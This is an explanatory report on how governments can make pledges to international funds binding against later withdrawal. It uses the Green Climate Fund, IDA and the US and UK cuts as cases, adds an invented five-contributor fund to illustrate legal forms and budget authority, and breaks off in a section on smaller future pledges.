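# How to make international pledges of money or computing power binding against withdrawal

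## What a pledge is and the points at which it can fail

An international pledge is a public promise, usually by a government, to contribute to a purpose that several countries share. Most pledges are of money, for funds that pay for vaccines, climate projects or development loans. Governments and companies can also pledge computing power ("compute"), meaning time on the chips that train and run AI systems. Both kinds of pledge come before any signed document, and the contributor may later cut, delay or cancel them. The UN fund for countries that suffer loss and damage from climate change had received only $446 million of the $817 million pledged by early 2026, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). Some of the difference was probably money not yet due, but some may never arrive, and nobody can tell on the day of an announcement which money that will be. Making a pledge binding means arranging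 in advance that the contributor delivers even if it later wants to withdraw.

### From announcement to spending

The Green Climate Fund (GCF), the largest UN fund devoted to climate projects, publishes enough financial information for a reader to trace a contribution from start to finish. It raises money in periodic rounds called replenishments, and the current one runs from 2024 to 2027. The totals below come from its *Status of the GCF resources, portfolio and pipeline* (2026) and cover all rounds up to spring 2026.

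| Stage reached | Who can still stop the money | GCF total |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The government, by never signing | $30.0bn pledged |
| Signed agreement | The legislature, by not voting the money; the government, by cancelling | $29.2bn signed |
| Appropriation (the legislature's authorisation to spend) | The finance ministry, by holding payment back; a later legislature, by reversing the vote | – |
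| Deposit of cash or promissory notes | For notes, the contributor's treasury, by refusing to honour them | $23.1bn received |
| Encashment (turning notes into cash) | The fund's board, by not approving projects | $17.8bn received as cash |
| Spending | The fund or the body running the project, by cancelling what remains | $24.0bn committed, $6.6bn disbursed |

Commitments exceed receipts because the Fund also earns investment income and collects loan repayments.

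After the announcement, the contributor signs an agreement with the Green Climate Fund and with the World Bank, which holds the money as trustee. The Fund aims for signature within a year, but it often takes longer. The June 2026 report lists Italy's €300 million for the current round as newly confirmed, more than two years after the round began. The agreement usually lists payment dates. The *Contribution Agreement (GCF-2)* with Luxembourg, for example, divides €50 million into eight instalments between December 2024 and June 2028, each due by a set date once the trustee has requested payment.

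A minister's signature alone does not release public money. The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026), a tracker dated 31 July, marks the contributions of Canada, Denmark, Finland and Norway as "subject to parliamentary approval". These are qualified commitments, in which part of what the government signed takes effect only once the legislature provides the money. The tracker still counts them as confirmed pledges, although the Fund's draft contributions policy (2023) had reserved that status for agreements without qualifications or conditions. Other contributors get legislative approval before signing.

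Contributors then pay in cash or in promissory notes, which are written promises to pay the trustee on demand. Under the draft policy, the Green Climate Fund would collect the cash over as many as nine years. Under the policy's indicative schedule, it would draw only 46 per cent of a contribution by the end of 2027, when the round closes, and the rest over the next five years. The Fund nonetheless rated the risk of a dishonoured note as low, because contributors usually need budget and legislative authority before they deposit one.

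In the first two rounds, contributors signed for about $19.2 billion, and by July 2026 they had paid or deposited all but about $22 million. This record makes contributors look more reliable than they were, because a cancelled sum can drop out of the tracker. The tracker lists a first-round pledge of $2 billion from the United States, fully paid, but the country had originally announced $3 billion, according to Third World Network's *Green Climate Fund Board unable to approve 3 projects* (2022).

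### Withdrawal, default and non-renewal

A contributor withdraws when it formally leaves or cancels a commitment, in whole or in part. The Green Climate Fund's *Contribution Agreement with the United Kingdom (GCF-2)* (2024) confirmed a contribution of £1,622.66 million, but in May 2026 the UK told the Fund that it would provide £815 million instead. Gabbatiss (2026) reported in *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor* that a Conservative government had made the pledge in 2023 and a Labour government halved it while cutting aid to spend more on security. By the end of July the UK had paid or deposited £655 million, which left £160 million still to provide under the new figure, compared with £968 million under the old one.

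A contributor defaults when it fails to pay while still bound to do so. In September 2022 the UK missed a payment to the same Fund, which unnamed sources put at $288 million. The UK's board member said it had "temporarily paused payments" because of pressure on the aid budget. The Fund could commit money only against cash and notes it already held, so, as Third World Network reported, it had to defer three projects that were otherwise ready for a decision. The UK later caught up, and the July 2026 tracker shows its whole £1.44 billion for that round as paid or deposited.

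Non-renewal means a contributor declines to pledge again when a round ends. The United States gave the Green Climate Fund nothing for 2020–23, and owed nothing because it had signed no agreement for those years. Non-renewal can do as much damage as a broken agreement. In April 2026 the Global Environment Facility, an older fund, raised $3.9 billion from a smaller group of donors than before. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) counts this as the facility's lowest round in 20 years.

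Each of these needs its own remedy. A fund can respond to default with the ordinary tools of debt collection, such as due dates, published arrears and penalties for lateness. To guard against withdrawal, it needs exit terms that set the notice period and the sums a contributor still owes after leaving. Neither remedy works against non-renewal, because the contributor owes nothing and has no agreement to leave. The fund can protect itself only by obtaining a longer promise, or more money up front, while the contributor is still willing.

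It can be unclear whether a failure is a withdrawal or a default. The UK's 2026 cut takes the form of a withdrawal, but the signed agreement stands until the parties amend it, so any instalment the UK skips before then is arguably a default. The GCF Observer Network's *Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026), a statement by civil-society groups, called the cut unprecedented for a signed contribution and noted that no Fund policy provides for such a cut. At the same board meeting, an observer argued that the UK legally owes the money, according to GCFWatch's *Daily Updates* (2026). In a separate debate there, the French member maintained that developed countries owe climate finance in general but nothing to this Fund in particular. The board postponed discussing an arrears policy until its next meeting.

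### The commitment problem

Pledges can fail in these ways even when governments make them in good faith. A government gets much of the reward for a pledge, in headlines and diplomatic credit, on the day it makes it, but pays for it out of later budgets. Clemence Landers, a co-author of the study behind the Center for Global Development's *Experts Sound Alarm on Looming Funding Crisis for International System*, observed that donors tend to launch new funds as a political signal, often with little money to follow. By the time the instalments are due, a different government may be in office and care less about the purpose. Economists call this a commitment problem. A government may no longer find it worthwhile to keep a promise that was worth making, and partners who foresee this will give the promise less weight from the start.

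Governments are also tempted to let others pay, which makes the problem worse. Suppose governments X and Y have each promised $100 million to a fund, and every $100 million the fund spends is worth $60 million to each government. The table shows each government's net gain in millions of dollars, with X's first.

| | Y pays | Y does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **X pays** | +20, +20 | −40, +60 |
| **X does not pay** | +60, −40 | 0, 0 |

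If Y pays, X gains $60 million by not paying and only $20 million by paying. If Y does not pay, X gains nothing by not paying and loses $40 million by paying. X is therefore $40 million better off not paying in either case, and the same is true of Y. So neither pays and both gain nothing, although each would have gained $20 million if both had paid.

The $40 million is X's $100 million contribution minus the $60 million benefit X itself gets from it. A penalty for non-payment will get X to pay only if X expects to lose more than $40 million from it. If X thinks there is only a 50% chance of being penalized, the penalty has to exceed $80 million.

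If an election brings in a government of X that values each $100 million of spending at $30 million, its gain from not paying rises to $70 million, and a penalty that held its predecessor may no longer be enough. Making contributions depend on each other deals with free-riding but does much less about a change of mind. A rule that Y stops whenever X stops could have kept the old government paying, since it would have been choosing between a net gain of $20 million and nothing. The new government gets $60 million in benefits for its $100 million even when both pay, a loss of $40 million, so it would prefer the scheme to collapse.

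The numbers are invented, and a single round of play leaves out the fact that governments deal with the same partners repeatedly, so a reputation for paying has some value to them. It is hard to say how much, but the UK's two episodes at the Green Climate Fund suggest that pressure on an aid budget can outweigh it.

### Binding oneself

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), is the classic treatment of the problem. It argues that a negotiator can gain an advantage over an opponent through a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a buyer would pay $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying "not a dollar more" is useless, because the seller knows it is untrue. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He is now better off walking away than paying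 $19,000, and once the seller can see this, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A contributor to a shared fund wants to reassure its partners, not corner them, but it can use the same mechanism by changing its own future incentives where others can see it do so.

Schelling also saw a weakness in his example, which is that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. A contract mostly moves the negotiation to somebody else, and it holds only if that person is hard to reach or has little reason to give way. He suggested betting with many people, so that buying them all off costs too much, or dealing with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

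A fund that depends on repeated pledging rounds is close to the opposite of such an institution. The Green Climate Fund expects to amend the UK's agreement to match the lower figure. It has good reason to accommodate a government that owes it money, because it will soon be asking the same governments for more. The draft timetable that GCFWatch described had the next pledging conference taking place by the end of 2027.

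"Irrevocable" is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on who would have to act to undo the pledge. A minister acting alone can drop a pledge made in a press announcement. Cancelling money that the legislature has voted may take another vote. Cancelling a debt under a signed agreement normally requires the consent of the other signatories, and under a treaty it may require the consent of every member. Once the cash is in a trustee's account, the trustee would have to send it back, and once a project has spent it, no one can take it back. The number of people who would have to act matters less than whether any of them would refuse. Even if the other signatories refuse to cancel a debt, they cannot make the contributor's treasury send the next instalment.

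There are five broad ways to move a pledge up this scale:

- Create a legal duty to pay, so that a missed instalment leaves a debt behind it.
- Move the asset out of the pledger's hands early, while the government that made the promise is still in office. A successor then has less left to withhold.
- Tie one contribution to others, so that a contributor who stops can no longer count on everyone else carrying on.
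- Raise the cost of leaving until it exceeds the gain from not paying, which was $40 million for the first government of X and $70 million for the second.
- Make the terms hard to rewrite. This closes off the friendly renegotiation that undoes Schelling's bet.

### A fund with five contributors

This report uses an invented fund to test these devices. Five governments, A to E, pledge it a total of $500 million, in equal annual instalments over five years.

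| Contributor | Total pledge | Each year | Share of fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200m | $40m | 40% |
| B | $100m | $20m | 20% |
| C | $75m | $15m | 15% |
| D | $75m | $15m | 15% |
| E | $50m | $10m | 10% |
| **All five** | **$500m** | **$100m** | **100%** |

The shares are deliberately unequal. Across the 13 international funds that the Center for Global Development examined, the same ten countries supplied between 60 and 97 per cent of the money, so a designer has to worry most about losing one large contributor. Here A pays more each year than any two of the others together. Suppose all five pay the first instalment and A then elects a government with other priorities. The fund has received $100 million, and $160 million of the remaining $400 million pledged depends on A.

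## Choosing the legal form of the commitment

After A's election, the hypothetical fund can claim the remaining $160 million only if the previous government signed something that made the money a debt. Governments can choose from four main legal forms, listed here from weakest to strongest. The times are approximate.

| Form | Typical wording | Who can give it | Time needed | If the money does not come |
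|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | "intends to", "should" | A minister or delegate, without a signature | One meeting | Reminders and publicity |
| Memorandum or arrangement | "will", often without fixed dates | A minister or senior official | Weeks or months | The same, unless a tribunal finds that the text binds |
| Contribution agreement | "will pay" or "shall pay", with a sum and dates | An authorised representative, often after a vote in the legislature | Months, sometimes more than a year | A debt |
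| Treaty duty to pay assessed contributions | "shall be borne by the Members" | A government representative signs, and the state then ratifies | Often years | A debt, plus penalties such as loss of voting rights |

*Informal and Political Agreements as Sources of Obligation* (Bantekas, 2023) states that a pledge by itself creates no legal obligation. The obligation arises when the government later commits to a stated amount in an agreement with the recipient. A pledging conference can therefore end with a large total that no one is legally obliged to provide.

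The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. The United States pledged $4 billion to its latest funding round in November 2024, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IDA21 cobbles together $100 billion replenishment in context of wider aid cuts* (2024). Four months later, the table of contributions in IDA's *Additions to IDA Resources* (2025) had no figure for the United States, only a note that its pledge was under review. The UK's £1.98 billion carried a similar note. Neither government had broken a legal obligation, because IDA had not yet asked anyone to sign.

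### How a tribunal decides whether a text binds

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a government from using its domestic law as an excuse for not performing, so a parliament's refusal to vote the money is normally no defence. The same principles apply to agreements between a state and an international organisation. A fund can rely on them only if the document it holds is legally an agreement, which the title alone does not determine.

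The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found that a joint communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers did not give it jurisdiction over a case Greece had brought against Turkey. As Bantekas recounts, the judges looked at the kind of transaction the communiqué recorded, its terms and the circumstances in which the two leaders drew it up. By contrast, the court found a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia binding. Its terms read like obligations, Kenya had registered it with the UN as a treaty, and Somalia did not object to the registration for about five years. Registration is evidence of what the parties intended, but it does not decide the matter alone.

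Tribunals can also disagree about the same document. Bantekas describes a commercial dispute in which a Chinese court treated a memorandum as binding, partly because both companies had carried out its terms. When the winning company tried to enforce the resulting award in the United States, a court there refused because it found no valid agreement to arbitrate.

A careful drafter can remove most of this doubt. Suppose A's lawyers are choosing between two clauses:

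- "A intends to contribute up to $200 million over five years, subject to the availability of funds."
- "A shall pay the trustee $40 million by 31 March in each year from 2027 to 2031."

If A signs the version with "intends", it can pay nothing and still keep its word. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, and the closing phrase lets A decide every year whether it has the money. The "shall pay" version gives the trustee a sum to claim and a date after which A is late. If the parties also include a date of entry into force and register the text with the UN, A will find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

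The Green Climate Fund's documents use the term "contribution agreement/arrangement", probably to accommodate governments such as the UK's, which reserve "agreement" and "shall" for texts they regard as legally binding and use "arrangement" and "will" for others. In the dispute over the UK's halved contribution, the Fund's title for the document, "contribution agreement", helps observers who argue that the UK still owes the money. But a tribunal would also read the payment clause and ask what both sides thought they were signing.

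Any tribunal is unlikely to enforce an unpaid pledge. Only states can be parties to a case at the International Court of Justice, so neither a fund nor its trustee can sue there. Unless the agreement provides for arbitration, a creditor with a valid claim may still have to negotiate for its money.

### When an announcement binds by itself

A state can bind itself without an agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. In 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would stop after that year's tests. In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the court held that these statements legally bound France. It reasoned that a public declaration binds a state that intends to be bound by it, even if nobody accepts it or gives anything in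 return. Since Australia now had what it wanted, the court found that there was nothing left to decide. It disposed of New Zealand's case on the same grounds, according to the court's summary.

Bantekas argues that this does not apply to money, so a minister who announces $200 million from a podium does not create a debt. His reason is that governments at donor conferences consistently treat their pledges as statements of intent and so do not intend to be bound. He acknowledges that a UN rapporteur's 1998 survey of unilateral acts did not distinguish pledges from promises in this way, which leaves the point slightly open. Pledges of money also differ from the French case because France's executive could call off a test on its own authority, whereas most governments need their legislature to approve each payment. This makes it less plausible that a minister meant to create a debt by announcing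 a pledge.

A government that wants its announcement to be legally binding can say so expressly and register the text with the UN. Egypt did this in 1957 with its declaration on the operation of the Suez Canal.

### Two working instruments

Funds rarely rely on announcements, because they can ask contributors to sign an agreement. The Green Climate Fund's 2023 draft policy requires contributors to confirm every pledge with an "unqualified and unconditioned" agreement or arrangement that has a fixed payment or deposit schedule. "Unqualified" excludes commitments that still need a legislature's vote, and "unconditioned" excludes those that depend on some other event, such as another government paying first. The fund can use the schedule to tell when a contributor is late.

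The Green Climate Fund's 2019 draft for the previous round used almost the same definition, but the later draft added that all parties must have signed. If a pledge never reaches this stage, the Fund records it as unconfirmed, publishes that status and writes to the contributor every quarter.

The Green Climate Fund's board adopted the updated policy, which the Fund lists as effective until the end of 2027. In practice, the Fund also counts some qualified commitments as confirmed, as its tracker shows.

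The International Development Association (IDA) uses a much shorter document. Its governors first adopt a resolution that sets the terms of the funding round for all contributors. In the draft resolution for the current round, which IDA published in March 2025, members only "intend" to take the governmental and legislative steps needed to provide the money. Each government then deposits a one-page instrument of commitment, notifying IDA that it "will make the subscriptions authorized for it" in a stated amount. No other party has to sign. Because the instrument refers to the resolution, the resolution's payment dates apply, and IDA does not have to negotiate a separate contract with each of more than 50 contributors. IDA regards the result as binding, since in its voting tables it assumes that members with outstanding commitments from earlier rounds "will fulfill their obligations".

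The International Development Association (IDA) accepts a qualified instrument from governments that cannot promise the whole sum before a vote. The instrument commits the government outright to the first part of the sum. For the rest, the government "undertakes to exercise its best efforts to obtain legislative approval" by the payment dates. Once it has the approval, it notifies IDA, and the rest becomes an ordinary debt. An older IDA resolution has the same arrangement, and the Global Environment Facility uses a very similar clause.

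Suppose A had deposited an instrument of this kind, with the first $40 million unqualified and the other $160 million dependent on votes in its legislature. A's new government would break its undertaking if it never asked for the money, but would owe nothing further if it asked and lost the vote. A harder case is a government that puts the request in its budget and lets its own members vote it down, because a fund would struggle to prove that this fell short of best efforts.

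Institutions disagree about how much weight to give a qualified promise. Under a 1982 UN bulletin on trust funds, a written commitment that still needs legislative approval counts only as a pledge, and Bantekas concludes that it has no legal effect until the qualification is removed. That conclusion understates the effect of IDA's version, which obliges the contributor to try to obtain that approval from the day it deposits the instrument. IDA counts qualified instruments towards the total it needs to start a round, but it will not promise the qualified money to borrowers until the contributor confirms legislative approval. That seems the right compromise, because IDA can start the round without promising borrowers money that may never arrive.

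### Voluntary promises and assessed dues

The UN uses both binding and non-binding commitments. The Funding Compact (United Nations, 2024), finalised in April 2024, is a "non-binding instrument for voluntary action" that covers voluntary funding for development work. It lists six things that member states "should" do, such as giving a larger share of their money without restricting its use, but sets no sums or deadlines. The UN reports each year to its Economic and Social Council on member states' collective progress, which puts little pressure on any one government.

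A single verb such as "will" is weak evidence that a commitment is binding. Under the Compact, UN agencies "will" do certain things, but they have no legal duty to do them because the whole document is non-binding. A government that signs IDA's form also states that it "will" do something, and in that form the word creates a debt.

According to the United Nations, funding for its sustainable development work did not grow significantly between 2015 and 2022, while total official aid rose by about 56 per cent. Ten governments supply about half of its voluntary development funding. These figures show how exposed an organisation is when it depends on voluntary contributions. They predate the 2024 Compact, so they cannot show whether it works.

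The UN's regular budget is based on Article 17 of its Charter, under which the organisation's expenses "shall be borne by the Members as apportioned by the General Assembly". A state consents to this once, when it joins. The Assembly then votes on the budget and on each member's share, and a member that is outvoted still owes its share.

Applied to A, whose new government takes office after the first $40 million, the forms produce these results:

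| What A's old government gave | What A owes for the remaining four years | What A owes in year six |
|---|---|---|
| An announcement | Nothing | Nothing |
| A qualified instrument covering only the first instalment outright | Best efforts to obtain $160m from its legislature | Nothing |
| An unqualified agreement | $160m, on the agreed dates | Nothing |
| A treaty with assessed dues, at the same budget and shares | $160m | 40% of whatever budget the members adopt, unless A has left |

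Assessed dues are the only form here that deals with non-renewal, because A has to leave the treaty to stop owing them. Under the other three, the fund has to ask A for a new promise when the five years end.

Assessed dues also carry a penalty, since the UN can take away the General Assembly vote of a member that falls far enough behind on them. The UN does not use this power over unpaid voluntary contributions, as Bantekas notes, so a government can drop a large voluntary pledge and keep its vote.

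### What a harder form costs

A treaty with assessed dues is the strongest legal form, but few funds have one because governments resist them. Bantekas observes that states join large financing projects enthusiastically at the political level but are very reluctant to accept legal obligations, and that negotiators often weaken multilateral treaties to attract more members. A weak treaty with many parties may oblige its members to do less than a well-drafted contribution agreement would.

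Treaties are also slow, because most states still have to ratify the text after negotiating it, and signing alone usually does not bind them to its terms. They are therefore a poor choice for an emergency fund. They better suit a small group with a long-term purpose, such as the four countries that created a trust fund for the Pacific state of Tuvalu by treaty in 1987.

Even the lighter forms take time. IDA held its pledging meeting in December 2024, and the World Bank's governors approved the package the following April, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IDA21 policy package disappoints as prospects for IDA countries continue to darken* (2025). IDA aimed to have enough signed instruments by 15 December 2025, a year after the pledges.

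Companies cannot be parties to a treaty between states. The World Bank's Prototype Carbon Fund, which took money from both governments and companies, had each participant sign its own agreement with the trustee. Bantekas classes these agreements as treaties when a government signed and as private contracts when a company did. A fund with both kinds of contributor can therefore give them all the same payment terms, but it needs to plan for different laws and courts depending on whether a government or a company stops paying.

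A more binding legal form may also reduce the amount pledged. Suppose donor A would announce a pledge of $200 million but sign a binding agreement for only $120 million. If there is a 50 per cent chance that A withdraws after paying the first $40 million, the announced pledge is worth $120 million on average ($40 million plus half of the remaining $160 million). Assuming A honours a signed agreement, both options bring in the same amount on average, and the fund should prefer the agreement because it can plan around a known sum. But if A is 80 per cent likely to pay the announced pledge in full, the pledge is worth $168 million on average, and insisting on a signed agreement would cost the fund an average of $48 million.

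Bantekas goes further and suggests that informal commitments can work better than treaties. His main example is the financing of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. These pledges are not legally binding, but governments have built so many projects and institutions around them that a powerful participant would lose a lot by leaving abruptly. He concedes that his thesis is untested and that governments may still cut their contributions when budgets are tight. His argument may explain why the system as a whole survives, but it gives a fund that needs $40 million from A next March little reason to count on the money.

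### Hardening the promise in stages

A fund does not need the strongest legal form from the start. It can take political pledges at a conference, be established by a resolution of an existing organisation, and then sign agreements with contributors one at a time. According to Bantekas, this order also lets governments point to the fund's early work when they ask their parliaments to approve the money. IDA's commitments also strengthen in stages, from pledge to qualified instrument to unqualified debt.

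A contributor can still drop out between any two stages. The American and British pledges to IDA came under review in such a gap, before there was anything to sign. A fund should therefore keep the gaps short, especially the one between the announcement and the first signature. It can sometimes eliminate that gap. In 2000, Germany and other governments issued a joint statement on a foundation to compensate victims of the Nazi era, and an agreement between Germany and the United States put the statement into effect the same day.

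The invented fund could circulate its contribution agreement months before the pledging conference and ask all five governments to sign it there. Each would commit outright to its first instalment and promise best efforts to obtain the rest by fixed dates. The fund would have $100 million in firm commitments by the end of the conference, and A's other $160 million would become a debt as its legislature approved it.

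## Securing domestic authority to pay

In the invented fund, A's other $160 million becomes a debt only as A's legislature approves it. Many real contributors are in the same position, because their constitutions forbid ministers to spend money that the legislature has not approved. A minister can therefore sign an agreement that binds the country internationally and still have no legal authority to pay.

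### Three ways of voting the money

The US Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. Congress passes most appropriations for foreign aid a year at a time, and the Antideficiency Act generally bars officials from committing the government to payments before Congress has provided the money. American officials therefore often make large pledges "subject to the availability of funds". If Congress does not appropriate the money, the condition is not met and the government owes nothing.

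In the UK, Parliament also votes on each department's funding every year, but a government with a majority rarely loses such a vote. The greater danger is that ministers change their own plans. The Treasury sets budgets several years ahead in a spending review, but ministers can reopen the review because it is government policy rather than law. The department responsible for aid can therefore sign a multi-year agreement and later have its budget cut.

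Other budgets separate permission to promise from permission to pay. The European Union's annual budget has one limit for the commitments officials may make and another for the cash they may pay out that year. A national parliament can do the same. Suppose country A's parliament votes $40 million in cash for the first year, plus authority to sign for another $160 million that falls due over the next four years. The ministry can then sign an unqualified agreement for the full $200 million. Later parliaments would still have to approve the cash, but they would be paying a debt that an earlier parliament authorised, and refusing would put A in default.

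| | Annual votes, as in the US | Annual votes within government plans, as in the UK | Multi-year commitment authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the legislature approves at the start | One year's money | One year's money | One year's money and a ceiling on promises for later years |
| Who can easily stop the third instalment | The legislature, or a president who never asks for the money | Ministers, by cutting the aid budget | Nobody, without breaking an authorised agreement |
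| What happens if the legislature does nothing | No payment | No payment, though a majority government normally gets its budget | No payment, but the debt stands |

No legislature can fully bind the next one. The UK Parliament can repeal any earlier Act, and Congress can repeal its own statutes. Multi-year authority still helps, because a later government that wants to stop paying has to default openly or negotiate a release, whereas under annual votes it can leave the money out of the budget.

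Annual votes also add risk because each one gives the legislature another chance to refuse. Suppose A's legislature has a 90 per cent chance of approving each of the four remaining $40 million instalments, and one refusal ends the payments for good. The fund then has about a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of receiving all four, and on average it receives about $124 million of the $160 million. A single vote on the whole sum, with the same 90 per cent chance, would yield $144 million on average. Legislators may be less willing to approve $160 million at once than $40 million, but the single vote yields more on average as long as its chance of passing is above about 77 per cent. The fund would also know the result before it promised anything to projects.

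### The American pledges to the Green Climate Fund

The White House announced in 2014 that the United States "intends to contribute $3 billion" to the Green Climate Fund's first round, as long as this did not exceed 30 per cent of all confirmed pledges. The United States signed a contribution arrangement with the Fund and the World Bank in March 2016 (Green Climate Fund, *Contribution Arrangement with the United States (IRM)*, 2023) and made its first payment, of $500 million, the same month (Institute for Policy Studies, 2016). The parties amended the arrangement in January 2017, the month Barack Obama left office, and by then his government had paid $1 billion.

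Donald Trump refused to deliver the remaining two-thirds of the pledge (World Economic Forum, 2019). But he did not formally cancel it, so Joe Biden was later able to resume payment and added another $1 billion. At the UN climate conference in Dubai in December 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a further $3 billion for the current round. That pledge depended on the availability of funds, and a divided Congress still had to authorise the money, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US pledges 3 billion for Green Climate Fund at COP28* (2023).

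When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States had promised $6 billion over the two rounds and paid $2 billion. On 27 January, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the country "rescinds any outstanding pledges" to the Fund, which cancelled the remaining $4 billion (Mathiesen, 2025, *Trump rescinds $4B in US pledges for UN climate fund*). Rubio did not need a vote in Congress because he was withdrawing promises, not repealing an appropriation.

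In January 2026 the United States also left the Fund and gave up its board seat. The Fund replied that the vacancy would not affect its operations. Schonhardt (2026) pointed out in *US ditches world's biggest climate fund* that the country would no longer have a say in how the Fund uses its money, including the $2 billion the United States had already paid. The departure also makes it harder for a later president to do what Biden did, because Biden could pick up an old pledge that was still open and a later president would have to make a new one.

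The cancellation would be a more serious breach if the United States had signed for the money. There is no sign that it had signed for the $3 billion announced in 2023, but the last $1 billion of the 2014 pledge is less clear. The World Bank's *Green Climate Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) gives the signed or effective American contribution as $2 billion, the same amount the country had paid. But those figures date from September 2025, eight months after Rubio's note, and the trustee may have lowered them to match the cancellation. If the GCF Observer Network is right that the UK's later cut to a signed contribution was unprecedented, the United States had signed only for what it paid. Even if it had signed for the full $3 billion pledged in 2014, the Fund would still have needed to know whether the arrangement made payment depend on Congress.

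### The British cut

The UK's cancelled money had much stronger legal backing, because a signed agreement covered the whole contribution. The Green Climate Fund's tracker marks four other contributors' money as subject to parliamentary approval, but not the UK's. Under its agreement with the Fund for the same round, Luxembourg "shall make payment" in dated instalments, and the payment clauses contain no condition about future budgets. The UK may have negotiated different wording, so Luxembourg's agreement is only a guide to the UK's.

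The Labour government that halved the UK's contribution to the Green Climate Fund in May 2026 had itself signed the agreement for the full amount in December 2024, five months after taking office. The change from a Conservative to a Labour government therefore does not explain the cut. Getting a signature before an election protects a fund from a successor with different views, but not from a government that changes its own priorities.

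The aid budget changed. According to Gabbatiss, the government planned to spend about £6 billion of aid on climate projects over three years, which roughly halves annual spending after adjusting for inflation and accounting changes. The UK's contribution to the current round will be about 45 per cent smaller than to the previous one. The Fund's executive director, Mafalda Duarte, told the board she expected this to have "a material impact on the delivery" of its projects.

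The signed agreement made some difference. The UK began amending it and still intends to provide half of the contribution, while the United States cancelled everything it had not paid. It is hard to know how much of this difference is due to the signature, since a government that wanted to stay in the Fund might have paid half anyway. Neither country's legislature had set aside money for the later instalments when the government promised them.

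The Fund's bookkeeping reflects this risk. The Green Climate Fund's *Audited Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026) include only promissory notes in contributions receivable, worth about $4.6 billion at the end of that year, and exclude instalments that governments have signed for but not yet deposited. The board can approve projects only against cash and notes, so the British cut reduces what the Fund can approve in future but does not take money from projects already approved.

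### How much of what governments pledge arrives

Adding the cancelled American sums back to the figures in the Green Climate Fund's tracker gives an estimate of how much of the money pledged to the Fund arrives. The table uses the exchange rates the Fund fixed for each round.

| Round | Originally pledged | Cancelled | Paid or deposited by July 2026 | Share of original pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
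| First, from 2014 | $10.3bn | $1.0bn (US) | $9.3bn | 90% |
| 2020–23 | $9.9bn | None | $9.8bn | Almost 100% |
| 2024–27 | $13.5bn | $4.0bn (US $3.0bn, UK $1.0bn) | $5.5bn | 41% so far |

Much of the money for the current round is not yet due, so its 41 per cent will rise, but it cannot go above about 70 per cent unless somebody restores the cancelled money or makes a new pledge. Over all three rounds, cancellations have removed about $5 billion of the $33.7 billion originally pledged, or 15 per cent.

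These losses are very unevenly spread. Two governments account for all of the $5 billion. The United States pledged nothing to the round that was delivered almost in full, where only €20 million from Italy is outstanding. An average delivery rate is therefore a poor basis for planning. If the invented fund expected to lose 15 per cent of its $500 million, it might hold $75 million in reserve. But the fund will probably either receive everything or lose a large contributor, and A alone could leave a gap of $160 million.

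Published totals can also lag behind a cancellation. At the end of July 2026 the tracker still listed the UK's full contribution as confirmed. A month earlier, according to GCFWatch, the Fund's staff had told the board that the British cut had reduced the round's total from $10.6 billion to $9.6 billion. Judging contributors' reliability from the tracker therefore requires comparing it with older editions and with news of cuts.

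Climate Funds Update (2026) found that contributors had signed agreements for just over 90 per cent of the current round's remaining pledges by January 2026, and the July tracker puts the figure at about 95 per cent. Getting pledges signed was therefore not the main difficulty, and the British cut came from the portion already signed.

### Whether money is safe once the legislature has voted it

After the legislature appropriates money, the responsible department must obligate it, which means entering into a legal commitment such as a signed contribution agreement, and then pay it out. A government can block the money at either stage.

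The legislature can cancel an appropriation by passing another law, which Americans call a rescission. The executive can also decline to spend money that the legislature has provided, which is called impoundment. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a US president who wants to cancel an appropriation must ask Congress, and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree in that time, the president must release the money.

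Most appropriations expire, however, which lets a president get around the law through what Americans call a "pocket rescission". Suppose A has the American rules, and its legislature has voted a $40 million instalment that expires on 30 September. On 1 September, A's president asks the legislature to cancel it and withholds the money in the meantime. The 45 days run into October, but the department loses its authority to commit the money on 30 September, so the president stops the payment without winning a vote.

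The Trump administration used this manoeuvre on foreign aid in 2025, while aid groups were already suing it over other money it had withheld. A lawsuit may not protect a fund in this position. A court has to act before the appropriation expires, or order the government to keep the money available afterwards. The fund also needs a plaintiff with the right to sue, and a foreign or international body may not want to take a major contributor to court.

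Shortening the time between the vote and the legal commitment is a better protection. Under American rules, an appropriation's expiry date limits new obligations, but the government can normally still pay those it has already made. If A's department had signed for the $40 million in March, A's government could not have stopped the payment by requesting cancellation in September and letting the appropriation expire. The fund can also ask A's legislature for an appropriation that remains available until spent. This removes the deadline the manoeuvre depends on, although the legislature can still repeal the appropriation.

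Obligated money is not completely safe either. If the contribution agreement lets the contributor terminate for its own convenience, a new government can do so. Money the contributor has already paid is safest. Rubio's note cancelled only "outstanding" pledges, and the Green Climate Fund's accounts credit the United States with the same $2 billion at the end of 2025 as a year earlier.

### A smaller pledge next time

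Domestic authority to pay for one funding round does not secure money for the next. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which raises money every three years, sought $18 billion in its eighth replenishment. By January 2026 it had pledges of $11.85 billion, about two-thirds of its target. The United States pledged $4.6 billion, down from $6 billion in the previous round.

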